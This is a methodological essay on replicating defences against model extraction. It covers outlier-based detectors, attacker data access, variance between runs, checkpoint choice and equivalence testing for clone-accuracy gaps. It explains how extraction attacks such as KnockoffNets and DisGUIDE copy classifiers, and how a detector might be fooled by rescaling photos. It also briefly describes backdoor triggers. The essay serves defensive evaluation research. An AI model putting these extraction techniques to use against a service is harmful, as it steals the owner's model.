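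That result seems to conflict with Atli and colleagues' bird clone, which reached 70.9 per cent with ImageNet queries, probably because their clone began from ImageNet weights. Zhang and colleagues attributed the better bird results in the original KnockoffNets paper to the same advantage. Their own fixed training recipe may also have lowered their clones' accuracy. When they replaced the ResNet-18 with a larger network, clone accuracy fell by an average of 29.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 47.3 per cent on CIFAR-100, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit every clone. So I am fairly confident in the direction of the effect, but I would not expect the same sizes in another set-up.

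The CIFAR-100 victims that researchers trained themselves for well-known attack papers average 69.0 per cent accuracy, against 78.5 per cent for the public models that Zhang and colleagues collected. Among well-trained public CIFAR-10 models, more accurate victims gave less accurate clones (a correlation of −0.69), but among the poorly trained ones from security research, more accurate victims gave more accurate clones (0.998). A grid measured on a weak victim may therefore look different on a good one.

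*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) varied the attacker's in-distribution access. Each attacker held some percentage of the victim's training images and filled the rest of a fixed budget, equal to the size of the training set, with other data. For a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5 per cent accuracy, the other data were noise, SVHN or CIFAR-100. Some attackers also received 20 million generated queries beyond this budget.

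The in-distribution images accounted for most of the clone's accuracy. An attacker with 10 per cent of the training set and no other queries got a clone with 79.2 per cent accuracy, and an attacker with 50 per cent got 92.1 per cent. On MNLI, a language task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same two shares gave 77.9 and 81.9 per cent, against 83.6 per cent for the victim. Out-of-distribution queries helped an attacker who had little in-distribution data, improving the CIFAR-10 result by up to 50 per cent at a 1 per cent share, but they added at most 1.4 per cent at a 50 per cent share.

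This puts a ceiling on what a defence built on outliers can achieve, because an attacker can always throw away the other answers and train on the in-distribution ones alone. For an attacker with share $s$ of the training set,

$$G(s)\le a_{\text{mixed}}(s)-a_{\text{in}}(s),$$

where $a_{\text{mixed}}$ is the accuracy of the undefended clone trained on everything and $a_{\text{in}}$ is the accuracy of the clone trained only on the in-distribution images. At a 50 per cent share on CIFAR-10 the ceiling is about 1 point, whatever the outlier set.

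Shafran and colleagues also built a victim similar to one defended by Adaptive Misinformation, except that its false answers are made up but consistent. Attackers who relied on out-of-distribution queries did about as well as attackers who sent no such queries, and sometimes worse, because the false answers spoiled their training data. The effect was weaker for some MNLI attacks, whose queries were sentences from Wikipedia or strings of real words and resembled the victim's own data.

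They use a straight line to explain why such queries work at all. Suppose the boundary between two classes is $y=\alpha x$, and honest users only send points with $x$ between 20 and 80. If the boundary continues straight outside that range, an attacker can find $\alpha$ from points anywhere. If the owner bends the boundary once on each side, the attacker has to estimate five numbers, or nine with two bends on each side. Points outside the range then reveal little about the boundary inside it, and the attacker doesn't know where the range begins.

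Both studies gave the attacker the victim's actual training images, which is generous because a real attacker would more often have similar images from elsewhere. Held-out images are a fairer test for a replication, and a column for mixed queries, say 10 per cent in-distribution, would also be useful in the grid.

### Changing what the defender trains on

There is much less evidence about the outlier set. In the best-known test of a defender's auxiliary data, Atli and colleagues put a detector in front of the victim. The detector, a ResNet-101 with frozen ImageNet weights and a new final layer, classifies each image as from the victim's distribution or not. They trained it on the victim's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photos. The attacker sent either 10,000 other ImageNet photos or 20,000 photos from OpenImages, another large general collection.

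Moving the attacker from ImageNet to OpenImages barely changed the results. The share of attack queries the detector caught stayed the same for the bird, retina, traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers, at 93, 99, 99 and 96 per cent, and fell from 63 to 61 per cent for the Caltech256 classifier.

This encouraging result for defenders may not extend to other kinds of queries, because ImageNet and OpenImages are both broad collections of ordinary web photos, and a detector trained on one should recognise the other. The test leaves out narrow query sets, drawings, medical scans and generated images. It also changes only the attacker's data, with the defender training on ImageNet throughout, so it doesn't show how a narrower or more unusual outlier set would affect the defence.

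Overlap between the victim's data and the attack queries reduced the detector's accuracy far more. ImageNet contains 42 per cent of Caltech256's classes but only 1 per cent of the bird species. On Caltech256, the detector caught 63 per cent of attack queries but accepted only 56 per cent of honest ones, which is close to chance. Three existing methods had the same difficulty. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of honest Caltech256 queries, they caught between 5 and 13 per cent of the ImageNet queries.

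Atli and colleagues then estimated the effect on the clone by shuffling the probabilities in the answers to attack queries. The Caltech256 clone's accuracy fell from 72.7 to 29.6 per cent, and the bird clone's from 70.9 to 20.1. These figures assume that the detector catches every attack query. It nearly does for retina images but misses many for Caltech256, so the 43-point drop on Caltech256 does not measure the effect of the defence they built.

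A direct test would hold the attack fixed and change only the outlier set. Such studies appear to be missing or hard to find. Xie and colleagues argue that detectors depend on the similarity between outliers and queries, but they too used one outlier set per victim and varied the attack instead. With TinyImageNet outliers, outlier exposure separated attack queries from CIFAR-10 images about equally badly for all three attacks, with an AUROC between 74 and 77 per cent at 6,000 queries. On MNIST, the AUROC was only about 60 per cent for JBDA but 100 per cent for generated images.

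Indirect evidence suggests that the match between the defender's and the attacker's data matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that training the defender's stand-in network on the attacker's own queries gave a stronger defence. A grid that varied the data on both sides would probably also show stronger defences where the two match.

The other is an accidental swap. For the CIFAR victims, the original EDM experiments used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier set, and the re-runs in *Isolation and Induction* used TinyImageNet. Both used the KnockoffNets attack with the same query sets. From the original to the re-run, the clone gap fell from 16.9 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11.8 to 7.1 points on CIFAR-100.

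A defence that depends on its outlier set would show a drop of that kind. But the re-run also had a weaker undefended clone on CIFAR-10 (79.6 per cent against 85.4), and the people running it had a competing defence to promote. The comparison is a good reason to do the experiment properly, which would need only one victim model, two or three outlier sets and the original attack.

### Shortcuts between datasets

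A defence can tell two datasets apart for reasons that have nothing to do with their content. Atli and colleagues note that benchmark datasets have distinct characteristics, so a car in CIFAR-10 doesn't look like a car in ImageNet. This may have affected their own experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign images from 32 to 224 pixels wide, which makes them blurry, while the ImageNet photos were sharp. The detector scored 99 per cent on traffic signs and 96 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, contains many animals and vehicles.

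The detector may have learned to recognise either traffic signs or blur. If it learned blur, an attacker could defeat it by shrinking each photo and enlarging it again, and the service would reject an honest customer who sent a sharp photo of a cat. The replicator can check this by shrinking the outliers and the queries to 32 pixels, enlarging them exactly as the victim's data was enlarged, and running the detector again. Colour, file compression and the normalisation of pixel values need the same treatment. Xie and colleagues report that they preprocessed all their images consistently, which is good practice but can't remove differences already present when the images were collected.

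It also helps to send benign queries from a new source, such as CINIC-10 photos for a CIFAR-10 classifier. If the defence treats these as attacks, it has probably learned to recognise the source of images rather than their content.

Auxiliary data may also share classes with the victim's training data. If the outlier set for a dog-breed classifier contains dogs, training pushes the victim to be unsure about some images it should recognise. If the query set contains dogs, part of the out-of-distribution column is actually in-distribution. Atli and colleagues retrained some of their bird detectors after removing the victim's images whose classes also appear in ImageNet. A ResNet-18 detector then caught 90 per cent of attack queries, up from 86 per cent, with no change for honest queries. Removing classes changes what the defence learns, so a replicator who does this should report the grid with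 and without the shared classes.

### Whether attackers have good data

How much weight the in-distribution column deserves depends on whether attackers can get images like the victim's training data. Defenders who rely on outliers assume they can't. Cheng and colleagues reject this assumption, which they trace to commercial services showing users only inputs and outputs and keeping training data confidential. The InI paper adds that attackers have limited money for queries.

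The attacker doesn't need the victim's training images, only others of the same kind. Someone copying a dog-breed classifier, for example, knows to look for photos of dogs. Atli and colleagues argue that public datasets, search engines and data vendors supply unlabelled data from any domain, so it is unrealistic to assume that an attacker lacks it. Their retina images came from a public Kaggle competition, though one might have expected retina scans to be hard to get. Defenders would have a better case with private data, such as a factory's photos of its own defective parts.

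Atli and colleagues expect their detector to accept only 50 per cent of honest queries when the attacker has such data, down from a higher share otherwise. They argue for this figure but did not measure it, and the exact value depends on the threshold. If honest and attack queries come from the same distribution, any detector flags the same proportion of both, so one that accepts 95 per cent of honest queries catches 5 per cent of attack queries.

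Shafran and colleagues agree that in-distribution data decides the outcome but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the danger, which they think papers often exaggerate. In their experiments, an attacker with in-distribution images did about equally well with the victim's probabilities, with its top class alone, and with the true labels. The victim therefore served only as a source of labels, which can be bought more cheaply elsewhere. They estimate that labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images costs $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who sends 20 million generated queries would have to pay less than $0.00012 for each to spend less than that. They allow exceptions such as medical data, where labels are expensive.

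Stealing a model is most worthwhile when images are easy to find and labels are not, as with scans that only a doctor can grade. An attacker in that position sends in-distribution queries, and a defence built on outliers does almost nothing against them. When images are scarce, attackers have to send something else, and the mismatched cells of the grid give the best estimate of the protection. The defence can also be worth having if it forces attackers to collect in-distribution data, since that takes time and money even when the final clone is just as good.

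According to Zhao and colleagues, current frameworks cannot quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints, so the answer has to come from experiments on the task in question. The replicator should report the columns separately and let the owner weigh them. In the invented grid, an owner who chose outlier set A and thought that half of all likely attackers had in-distribution images and half had images like B's would expect a gap of (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5 points, compared with 30 in the matched cell of the same row.

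## Measuring variation between runs

Each cell of the grid comes from one victim, one query set and one clone. A second run would give a different number in every cell, and a replicator needs to know how much these numbers vary to judge a clone gap. They can measure the variation by repeating the experiment, but the result depends on which parts they repeat.

### Where runs differ

The victim varies between runs because its starting weights, the order of its training images and any random cropping or flipping all depend on the seed. A defence adds its own random choices, such as which outliers fall into each batch. Cheng and colleagues report a standard deviation (the typical distance of one run from the average) of 0.37 points for the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier over five runs, and 1.25 points for CIFAR-100. The clones may vary more. A dog-breed classifier is trained on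 dog photos, so its answers to cat photos are largely left to chance, and an attacker with cat photos trains the clone on those answers.

Next, the attacker draws the query set. Fifty thousand photos are less than 5 per cent of ImageNet, so another draw might contain more images that the victim assigns to rare classes. In a data-free attack, the generator's starting weights and input noise have a similar effect.

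Each time the clone is trained, it gets new starting weights and a new order of images, so clones differ between runs. *DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023), a data-free attack, relies on such differences. It trains two clones on the same images and answers, starting from different weights, and teaches a generator to make images on which they disagree. If the two clones came out identical, the generator would have nothing to learn from.

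Fixing every seed does not remove all the variation between runs. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) got different results from different GPU models and different versions of PyTorch. They could not make one of their five tasks, image segmentation, exactly repeatable.

After training, the replicator has to decide which checkpoint to score. A checkpoint is a copy of the clone saved at some point during the attack, and accuracy can change a lot from one to the next.

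The last source of variation is the test set. With $n$ test images and a true accuracy $a$, the measured accuracy has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For a clone with 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error from the finite test set is 0.3 points with 10,000 images and about 0.95 points with 1,000. Running more seeds doesn't reduce this error if every clone is tested on the same images. Part of it cancels when the replicator subtracts one clone's accuracy from another's, because an image that is hard for one clone is often hard for the other.

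Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of variation affects results in ordinary training. Their tasks were image classification on CIFAR-10, image segmentation, two language tasks and a prediction problem from immunology. For each source, they re-ran training 200 times, changing that source's seed each time and keeping everything else fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the training examples and retuning the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) from scratch each caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

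These experiments did not involve extraction, where a clone also inherits the variation in its victim, so the proportions may not carry over. But they give good reason to distrust error bars based only on changing the starting weights. When Bouthillier and colleagues tuned a model once and then changed only its starting weights, 100 runs estimated its average performance no better than about two fully independent runs would have, even on the most favourable task. When they changed every seed, still tuning only once, the runs were as informative as between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task, and needed no more computing. They therefore recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

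### Why five clones of one victim are not five replications

Suppose a replicator trains one defended victim, attacks it five times with new seeds, and reports the average result of the five clones. If that victim happens to be unusually easy to copy, that will improve all five clones. The five runs measure variation in the attack but not in the defence, which is a procedure for training or modifying victims that the replicator has carried out only once.

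Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes an experiment in which a researcher counts the synapses on 100 cells from one treated rat and 100 cells from one untreated rat. A test that treats the 200 cells as independent observations is wrong, because any difference between the groups could be a difference between the two rats. *What is the optimum design for my animal experiment?* cites a survey of animal studies that applied a treatment at one level, such as the parent, and measured its effect at another, such as the offspring. Half of the studies contained pseudoreplication, and only 22 per cent had genuine replication.

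With $V$ victims and $C$ clones of each, the variance of the average clone accuracy $\bar c$ is

$$\text{Var}(\bar c)=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{V}+\frac{\sigma_C^2}{VC},$$

where $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation between victims and $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation between clones of the same victim. Extra clones reduce only the second term. Say $\sigma_V$ is 1.0 points and $\sigma_C$ is 0.8. One victim with five clones gives a variance of $1.0+0.64/5=1.128$, and a standard error of 1.06 points. Five victims with one clone each give $1.0/5+0.64/5=0.328$, and a standard error of 0.57. Both designs need five attacks.

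The clone gap is the difference between two such averages, one for the defended arm and one for the undefended arm. If the two arms are independent, their variances add, so the gap's standard error is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single average.

| Victims per arm | Clones of each | Standard error of one arm | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
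| 5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The replicator with one victim per arm won't see the problem in their own results. Their five clones have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the usual calculation gives a standard error of $0.8/\sqrt5=0.36$ for each arm and 0.51 for the gap. The true standard error of the gap is 1.50, about three times as large. This underestimate is why ignoring the grouping produces false positives, as *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* warns.

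Bouthillier and colleagues reach the same result by a different route. They give the variance of the average of $k$ runs whose results have an average correlation $\rho$:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

In the example, a single clone has a total variance $\sigma^2$ of 1.64. Two clones of the same victim share 1.0 of that, so $\rho$ is 0.61. With $k=5$ the formula gives 1.128 again. The second term approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as $k$ grows, so adding clones cannot bring the variance below 1.0.

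The same thing happens with anything else the runs share. If five victims receive the same 50,000 photos, the effect of that particular draw is common to every clone and doesn't average out, so each repeat should use a new draw from the source. Tuning a threshold on one victim and reusing it on the others has a similar effect, though tuning it separately for each victim may be impractical.

The simplest way to analyse several clones per victim is to average each victim's clones and treat the averages as the data. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* recommends this for repeated measurements in biology. Suppose three defended victims have two clones each, with accuracies of 51.2 and 50.4 per cent for the first victim, 49.0 and 50.0 for the second, and 52.1 and 52.5 for the third. The averages are 50.8, 49.5 and 52.3, and the standard error of their mean is 0.81 points.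 Treating the six clones as independent would give 0.54.

These numbers also give estimates of the two standard deviations. The variance within victims is 0.30, so $\sigma_C$ is about 0.55. The variance of the averages is 1.96. Subtracting the $0.30/2=0.15$ that comes from the clones leaves 1.81, so $\sigma_V$ is about 1.3. With only three victims these estimates are rough, but they are good enough to decide how to use the remaining computing time.

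If training a victim with its defence takes $a$ hours and an attack takes $b$, the best number of clones per victim is about

$$C=\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_V}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 1.0 between victims and 0.8 between clones of the same victim, and a victim takes four times as long to train as to attack, the best number of clones per victim is 1.6, so one or two are enough. A data-free attack that sends 20 million queries may take longer than training the victim, in which case one clone per victim is best. Many clones per victim make sense only when the victim takes very long to train or the attack's results vary widely between clones of the same victim.

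An owner who has already trained the model they intend to deploy can measure how well it resists copying by attacking it repeatedly. Someone replicating a published defence is testing the procedure rather than a single model, so they need several victim models.

### Choosing the checkpoint

In a data-free attack, the images the generator produces change as the attack goes on, so the clone may lose some of what it has learned. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) plots the clone's test accuracy throughout a DisGUIDE attack on a CIFAR-10 victim. An attacker who stopped at 7.4 million queries would have had a clone with 51.43 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.10 per cent at 8.8 million.

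A data-free attacker can't plot this curve because it has no labelled images like the victim's training data. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the quality of the clone depends on when the attack happens to end.

Those two checkpoints are probably an extreme case. Nguyen and colleagues also divided the 10 million queries into quarters and averaged the clone's accuracy over the checkpoints in each. For DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, the averages were 41.90, 61.20, 73.40 and 80.94 per cent. The checkpoint at 7.4 million queries, in the third quarter, was 22 points below that quarter's average. They scored the clone every 200 steps, or about 49 times per quarter at 256 queries a step. With that many checkpoints, their 95 per cent interval of ±0.80 points implies a standard deviation of about 3 points between checkpoints. A 22-point dip is unlikely with that spread, so the plotted run was probably a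 different and less stable one.

That interval is also easy to misread. It measures the uncertainty in the average over one stretch of an attack, not how much the result would change with a new seed. It understates even that uncertainty, because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other.

Papers score clones in several ways, and some of them assume information that the attacker lacks.

| Accuracy reported | What the attacker needs to obtain such a clone | Effect on the measurement |
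|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint | Nothing | Realistic, but depends on one noisy moment |
| Average accuracy over the last checkpoints | Nothing: it is what they can expect if they stop at a random moment in that period | Realistic and steadier |
| Best checkpoint on the attacker's held-out queries | Part of the query budget | Only as reliable as the victim's answers |
| Best checkpoint on the test set | Labelled images like the victim's training data | Too high, more so with more checkpoints |

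A clone's best checkpoint accuracy overstates its typical accuracy because it is the largest of many noisy numbers. If ten independent checkpoints have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will on average be 4.6 points above a typical one. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it will be about 0.8 points above. So if the defended clone varies by 3 points and the undefended clone by 0.5, choosing the best checkpoint for both shrinks the clone gap by nearly 4 points. The defended clone plausibly does vary more, since learning from distorted or inconsistent answers probably makes training less stable. Neighbouring checkpoints are related, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still distort the gap.

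An attacker can hold out some queries to choose a checkpoint, but this works better with real photos than with generated images. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, a clone that scored well on generated validation images did much worse on the real test set. The method can also fail if a service defends itself by answering suspicious queries with false labels. The held-out answers are then false too, and the checkpoint that matches them best may be the one that has learned the most false labels.

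An attacker with 500 labelled dog photos could compare clones much more reliably. The standard error at 75 per cent accuracy would be about 2 points, small enough to tell a clone at 51 per cent from one at 74. But the attack would no longer be data-free, and a paper that reports the best accuracy for a data-free attack gives the attacker this advantage without saying so.

A replicator should report the test accuracy of the final checkpoint, or the average over the last few, as the main result, and should choose between these before running anything and apply the same rule to both arms. The best test accuracy is still useful to a cautious model owner as an upper limit on what a lucky attacker would get.

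Some defences interrupt the attack by blocking the attacker's account. Nguyen and colleagues found that clones were generally less accurate and less stable early on, and Rosenthal and colleagues reduce the learning rate at 40 and 80 per cent of the planned budget. An attacker who loses access halfway therefore has a clone that has not yet reached the more stable part of training. The replicator should score the clone at the moment of the block and again after further training on the answers already collected, which requires no more queries.

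### How extraction papers report their runs

Extraction papers often put a number after a ± sign, which can be the standard deviation, the standard error or a 95 per cent interval for the average. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the three values would be ±2, ±0.9 and about ±2.5 points.

| Source | Repeats | What changed between repeats | Number after the ± |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 5 | The attack; on CIFAR-10, every run copied one victim supplied with an earlier attack | 95 per cent interval of the average |
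| Cheng and colleagues | 5 | Not specified in the main text | Standard deviation |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One final accuracy per attack and dataset | Only the checkpoint, in their results by quarter | 95 per cent interval over checkpoints |

Rosenthal and colleagues state that their interval measures variation in the attack against a fixed victim. The size of that variation depends on the setting, so a replicator can't use a noise estimate from one setting in another. Under DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 clones reached an accuracy of 94.02 ± 0.25 per cent with soft labels and 87.93 ± 1.74 per cent with hard labels.

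The interval also does not cover what happens when another team runs the attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, DisGUIDE reached 81.82 per cent on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and 10 million queries, about 6 points less than Rosenthal and colleagues had reported with 8 million. On CIFAR-100 it reached 50.21 per cent, compared with the published 62.04 ± 1.03. The original experiments scaled the victim's images to the same numerical range as the generator's output. Nguyen and colleagues noticed this step, which a real attacker could rarely match, and left it out. They also started the clones at a lower learning rate. Whatever the cause, the difference between the two teams' results was several times larger than the published intervals.

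The five repeats in Cheng and colleagues' comparison probably include other people's runs. Their clone accuracies for an undefended CIFAR-10 victim and for one defended with MeCo, with both soft and hard labels, match Wang and colleagues' published figures after rounding. New runs with standard deviations of 1 or 2 points would almost never match so closely, so Cheng and colleagues almost certainly copied these figures. Copying results saves computing, and Rosenthal and colleagues say they did it for rival attacks. But it means that the two sides of the comparison used different victims and different code, and the standard deviations don't reflect those differences.

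Three runs can also be too few to describe an attack that sometimes fails outright. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve attacks on graph neural networks, which classify items by their own features and their links to other items, and averaged the results over three seeds. On a network of computer products that customers bought together, one attack produced clones that agreed with the victim on 67.9 per cent of test items, with a standard deviation of 45.4 points. Two runs at about 94 per cent and one at about 15 would give those figures. When Zhao, Shen and colleagues re-ran a data-free attack with ten seeds, between three and six of the ten runs collapsed, and the averages changed.

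No attacker would end up with a clone whose agreement is close to an average like 67.9. An attacker whose clone failed would probably notice that it disagreed with the victim on fresh queries, and would try again. If one of three runs collapsed by chance in the defended arm and none did in the undefended arm, the defence would appear to reduce agreement by 26 points even if it had no effect. For attacks that sometimes collapse, the replicator should report how many runs collapsed and show the median or the best run alongside the average.

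Research on backdoors offers a better example of how to report variation between runs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and re-ran a selection of the defences. For one configuration, CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, they ran ten independent trials of each defence and plotted the whole distribution of results. Accuracy on clean images was stable for most defences, but the attack's success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half.

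Extraction defences may well behave in the same way. Cheng and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 95.46 ± 0.08 per cent, while its clones had an accuracy of 40.70 ± 2.89 per cent. A replicator who finds that the defended model's accuracy barely changes between seeds has therefore learned very little about how stable the protection is.

Abad and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include repeated runs and report their spread as the standard deviation, the interquartile range and the coefficient of variation. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the results, and a single collapsed run hardly affects it. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. It is 0.9 per cent for Cheng and colleagues' undefended clones (87.36 ± 0.78) and 7.1 per cent for the defended ones. The coefficient suits accuracies but not the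 clone gap, because dividing by a gap close to zero gives a huge and meaningless number.

Their successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, so they ran ten trials for only one configuration. A replicator with a large grid can likewise repeat only the most important cells, although the noise in those cells may not match the noise in the others. With only five runs, it is easiest to print all five results, the number of victims, the number of clones of each and which seeds changed, so that readers can calculate whatever measure of variation they prefer.

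### Pairing runs

A replicator can also reduce the noise in the gap by making the defended and undefended arms share as much of their randomness as possible. In a paired design, run 1 uses the same query images, starting weights for the clone and image order in both arms. Run 2 uses a new set of choices, again shared by both arms. The replicator computes the gap within each pair and averages the gaps. If one draw of photos is especially good for copying, it improves both clones, and the subtraction removes most of its effect.

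For accuracies with standard deviations $\sigma_U$ in the undefended arm and $\sigma_D$ in the defended arm, and a correlation $\rho$ between the members of a pair, the variance of one difference is

$$\sigma_U^2+\sigma_D^2-2\rho\,\sigma_U\sigma_D.$$

For independent runs, the variances of the two arms add. Bouthillier and colleagues instead give the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_U+\sigma_D$, which is the worst case. In the earlier example, with one clone per victim, each arm has a standard deviation of 1.28 points, so five independent runs per arm give a standard error of 0.81 points for the gap. Five pairs with a correlation of 0.5 reduce it to 0.57, the same as ten independent runs per arm, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 0.36.

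Some defences, such as rounding the probabilities, only alter the answers of a finished model. The replicator can then attack the same trained victim with and without the defence, which cancels out much of the variation between victims. Several victims are still necessary, because this pairing does not remove any variation in how well the defence works from one victim to another.

Defences that change how the victim trains, such as Adaptive Misinformation, the Ensemble of Diverse Models and InI, need a separate victim in each arm. The two victims can share starting weights and image order, but their training soon diverges because their losses differ. They can't share starting weights if their architectures differ, as with MISLEADER, which replaces the original classifier with three others. In data-free attacks, the generated images depend on the clones, which depend on the victim's outputs,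 so the two query sets diverge even if the generators start out identical.

In such cases the correlation may be close to zero. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing anyway when in doubt, since it does no harm. With very few runs, though, pairing does a little harm, because five differences give a less reliable estimate of the spread than ten separate accuracies.

Using the same seed number in both arms does not guarantee a paired design. If the defended victim's training draws extra random numbers to pick its outliers, every later choice that uses the same stream of random numbers will differ from the undefended arm. Bouthillier and colleagues had a similar problem because their version of PyTorch used a single generator for both the starting weights and the random choices made during training. Giving each component its own seed and saving the list of query images to a file that both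 arms read solves this problem. Both arms should also run on the same GPU model and the same software, or a difference between machines could be mistaken for an effect of the defence.

Language-model researchers already use a form of pairing. The benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) pairs each clone of a protected model with a clone of the unprotected model made by the same attack. It subtracts the second clone's accuracy from the first's, so a negative value means that the defence helped, whereas a positive clone gap means this.

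In the crossed grid, each victim is attacked with all three query sets, so some comparisons are already paired. The smallest version needs 15 victims and 45 clones for five repeats. To measure the loss from mismatched auxiliary data, the replicator compares two clones of the same victim, one trained on matched queries and one on mismatched queries. A victim that is unusually easy to copy tends to raise both clones' scores, so the replicator can often measure the effect of changing the auxiliary data more precisely than the protection from the defence.

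## Reading a small gap between defended and undefended models

In the running example, with five victims per arm and one clone of each, the clone gap has a standard error of 0.81 points. Suppose a replicator runs that experiment on the dog-breed classifier, and the clones average 85.0 per cent without the defence and 83.8 per cent with it, a gap of 1.2 points. The replicator needs to know whether the true gap differs from zero, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether it would last if the attacker sent more queries. A gap can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the other two.

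### Testing against zero and against a meaningful gap

A confidence interval around the measured gap $G$ is

$$G \pm t\cdot\text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error and $t$ depends on the number of runs and the level of confidence. With five runs in each arm, $t$ is 2.31 for a 95 per cent interval, so the interval is 1.2 ± 1.9, or −0.7 to 3.1. If many replicators repeated the whole experiment, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true gap. This one contains zero, so the experiment has not shown that the defence works. The corresponding p-value is about 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

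The interval also contains 3 points, a gap that might be worth having, so the result doesn't show that the defence failed. With only two victims per arm, the standard error would be 1.28 and $t$ would be 4.30. A measured gap of 5 points would then have an interval from −0.5 to 10.5 and count as "not significant". If a non-significant result were enough to show that a defence fails, anyone could refute any defence by running too few seeds.

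To show that a defence does nothing useful, the replicator has to rule out the gaps that would be useful. Suppose they fixed the smallest meaningful gap at 3 points before the experiment. An equivalence test then starts from the assumption that the true gap is at least that large, in one direction or the other, and asks whether the data contradict it. The standard version, two one-sided tests, comes from drug regulation, where a maker of a generic drug has to show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. Both tests have to reject their assumption at the 5 per cent level:

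- If the true gap were 3 points or more, a measured gap of 1.2 would be (1.2 − 3)/0.81 = −2.2 standard errors away. The p-value is about 0.03.
- If the true gap were −3 points or less, so that the defence helped the attacker, it would be (1.2 + 3)/0.81 = 5.2 standard errors away. The p-value is below 0.001.

Both tests reject, so the replicator can conclude that the gap is smaller than 3 points in either direction. A 90 per cent interval gives the same result, since here it runs from −0.3 to 2.7 and lies entirely between −3 and 3. The level is 90 rather than 95 because each test is run at the 5 per cent level. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends the 95 per cent interval for comparisons with zero and the 90 per cent interval for equivalence. The upper end matters most for a defence, so a replicator who only wants to claim that the protection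 is too small can leave out the test at −3.

The conclusion depends on setting the smallest meaningful gap at 3 points. If it were 2, the interval from −0.3 to 2.7 would cross it, and the same ten clones would give an inconclusive result. The replicator has to choose the number before seeing the results, because anyone could otherwise claim equivalence by choosing a number just above the interval, such as 2.8. If nobody fixed a number in advance, the replicator can still report the result honestly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of changes in AI models used as graders, gives the smallest margin that would contain each 90 per cent interval and treats it as an exclusion bound. In the example, the data exclude gaps of 2.7 points or more, and readers can decide for themselves whether a gap of 2.6 would matter.

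### How many runs a small gap needs

The number of victims per arm needed to detect a true gap $g$ is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{2\tau^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{g^2}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of clone accuracy when the replicator repeats everything, including training the victim. The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent interval, and the 0.84 gives that interval an 80 per cent chance of excluding zero if the true gap is $g$. An experiment can therefore reliably detect gaps of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.3 points in the example. That experiment had little chance of detecting a true gap of 1.2 points.

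Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive the matching formula for showing that a gap is smaller than a margin $\delta$:

$$n\ge\frac{2\tau^2(1.645+1.28)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This assumes the true gap is exactly zero, which is the easiest case. The table uses $\tau=1.28$ from the running example. Knopov and Shvai do not trust their formula below five runs and advise raising any smaller result to five. The table does this in both columns.

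| Gap of interest, in points | Victims per arm to detect it | Victims per arm to rule it out, if the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 26 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 103 | 113 |

Halving the gap that a replication must resolve quadruples the number of victims it needs. Few replicators can train a hundred victims per arm, so most cannot resolve gaps of half a point unless pairing greatly reduces the noise. In a paired design, the variance of the difference within a pair replaces $2\tau^2$. Ruling out a larger gap is also harder if the true gap is not zero. Five victims per arm would give about a 90 per cent chance of excluding a 3-point gap if the true gap were zero, but only about a 63 per cent chance if it were 1.2 points.

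Very small experiments can have little chance of showing that two methods are equivalent. In the case that motivated Knopov and Shvai's work, Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The average AUROCs differed by 0.6 points, which was within the 1-point margin, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. Knopov and Shvai then simulated the experiment with the same amount of noise. Even if the two methods had been identical, two runs each would have shown equivalence only about 3 per cent of the time. Showing it 80 per cent of the time would have taken 12 runs each, or about 42 if the true difference was the measured 0.6 points.

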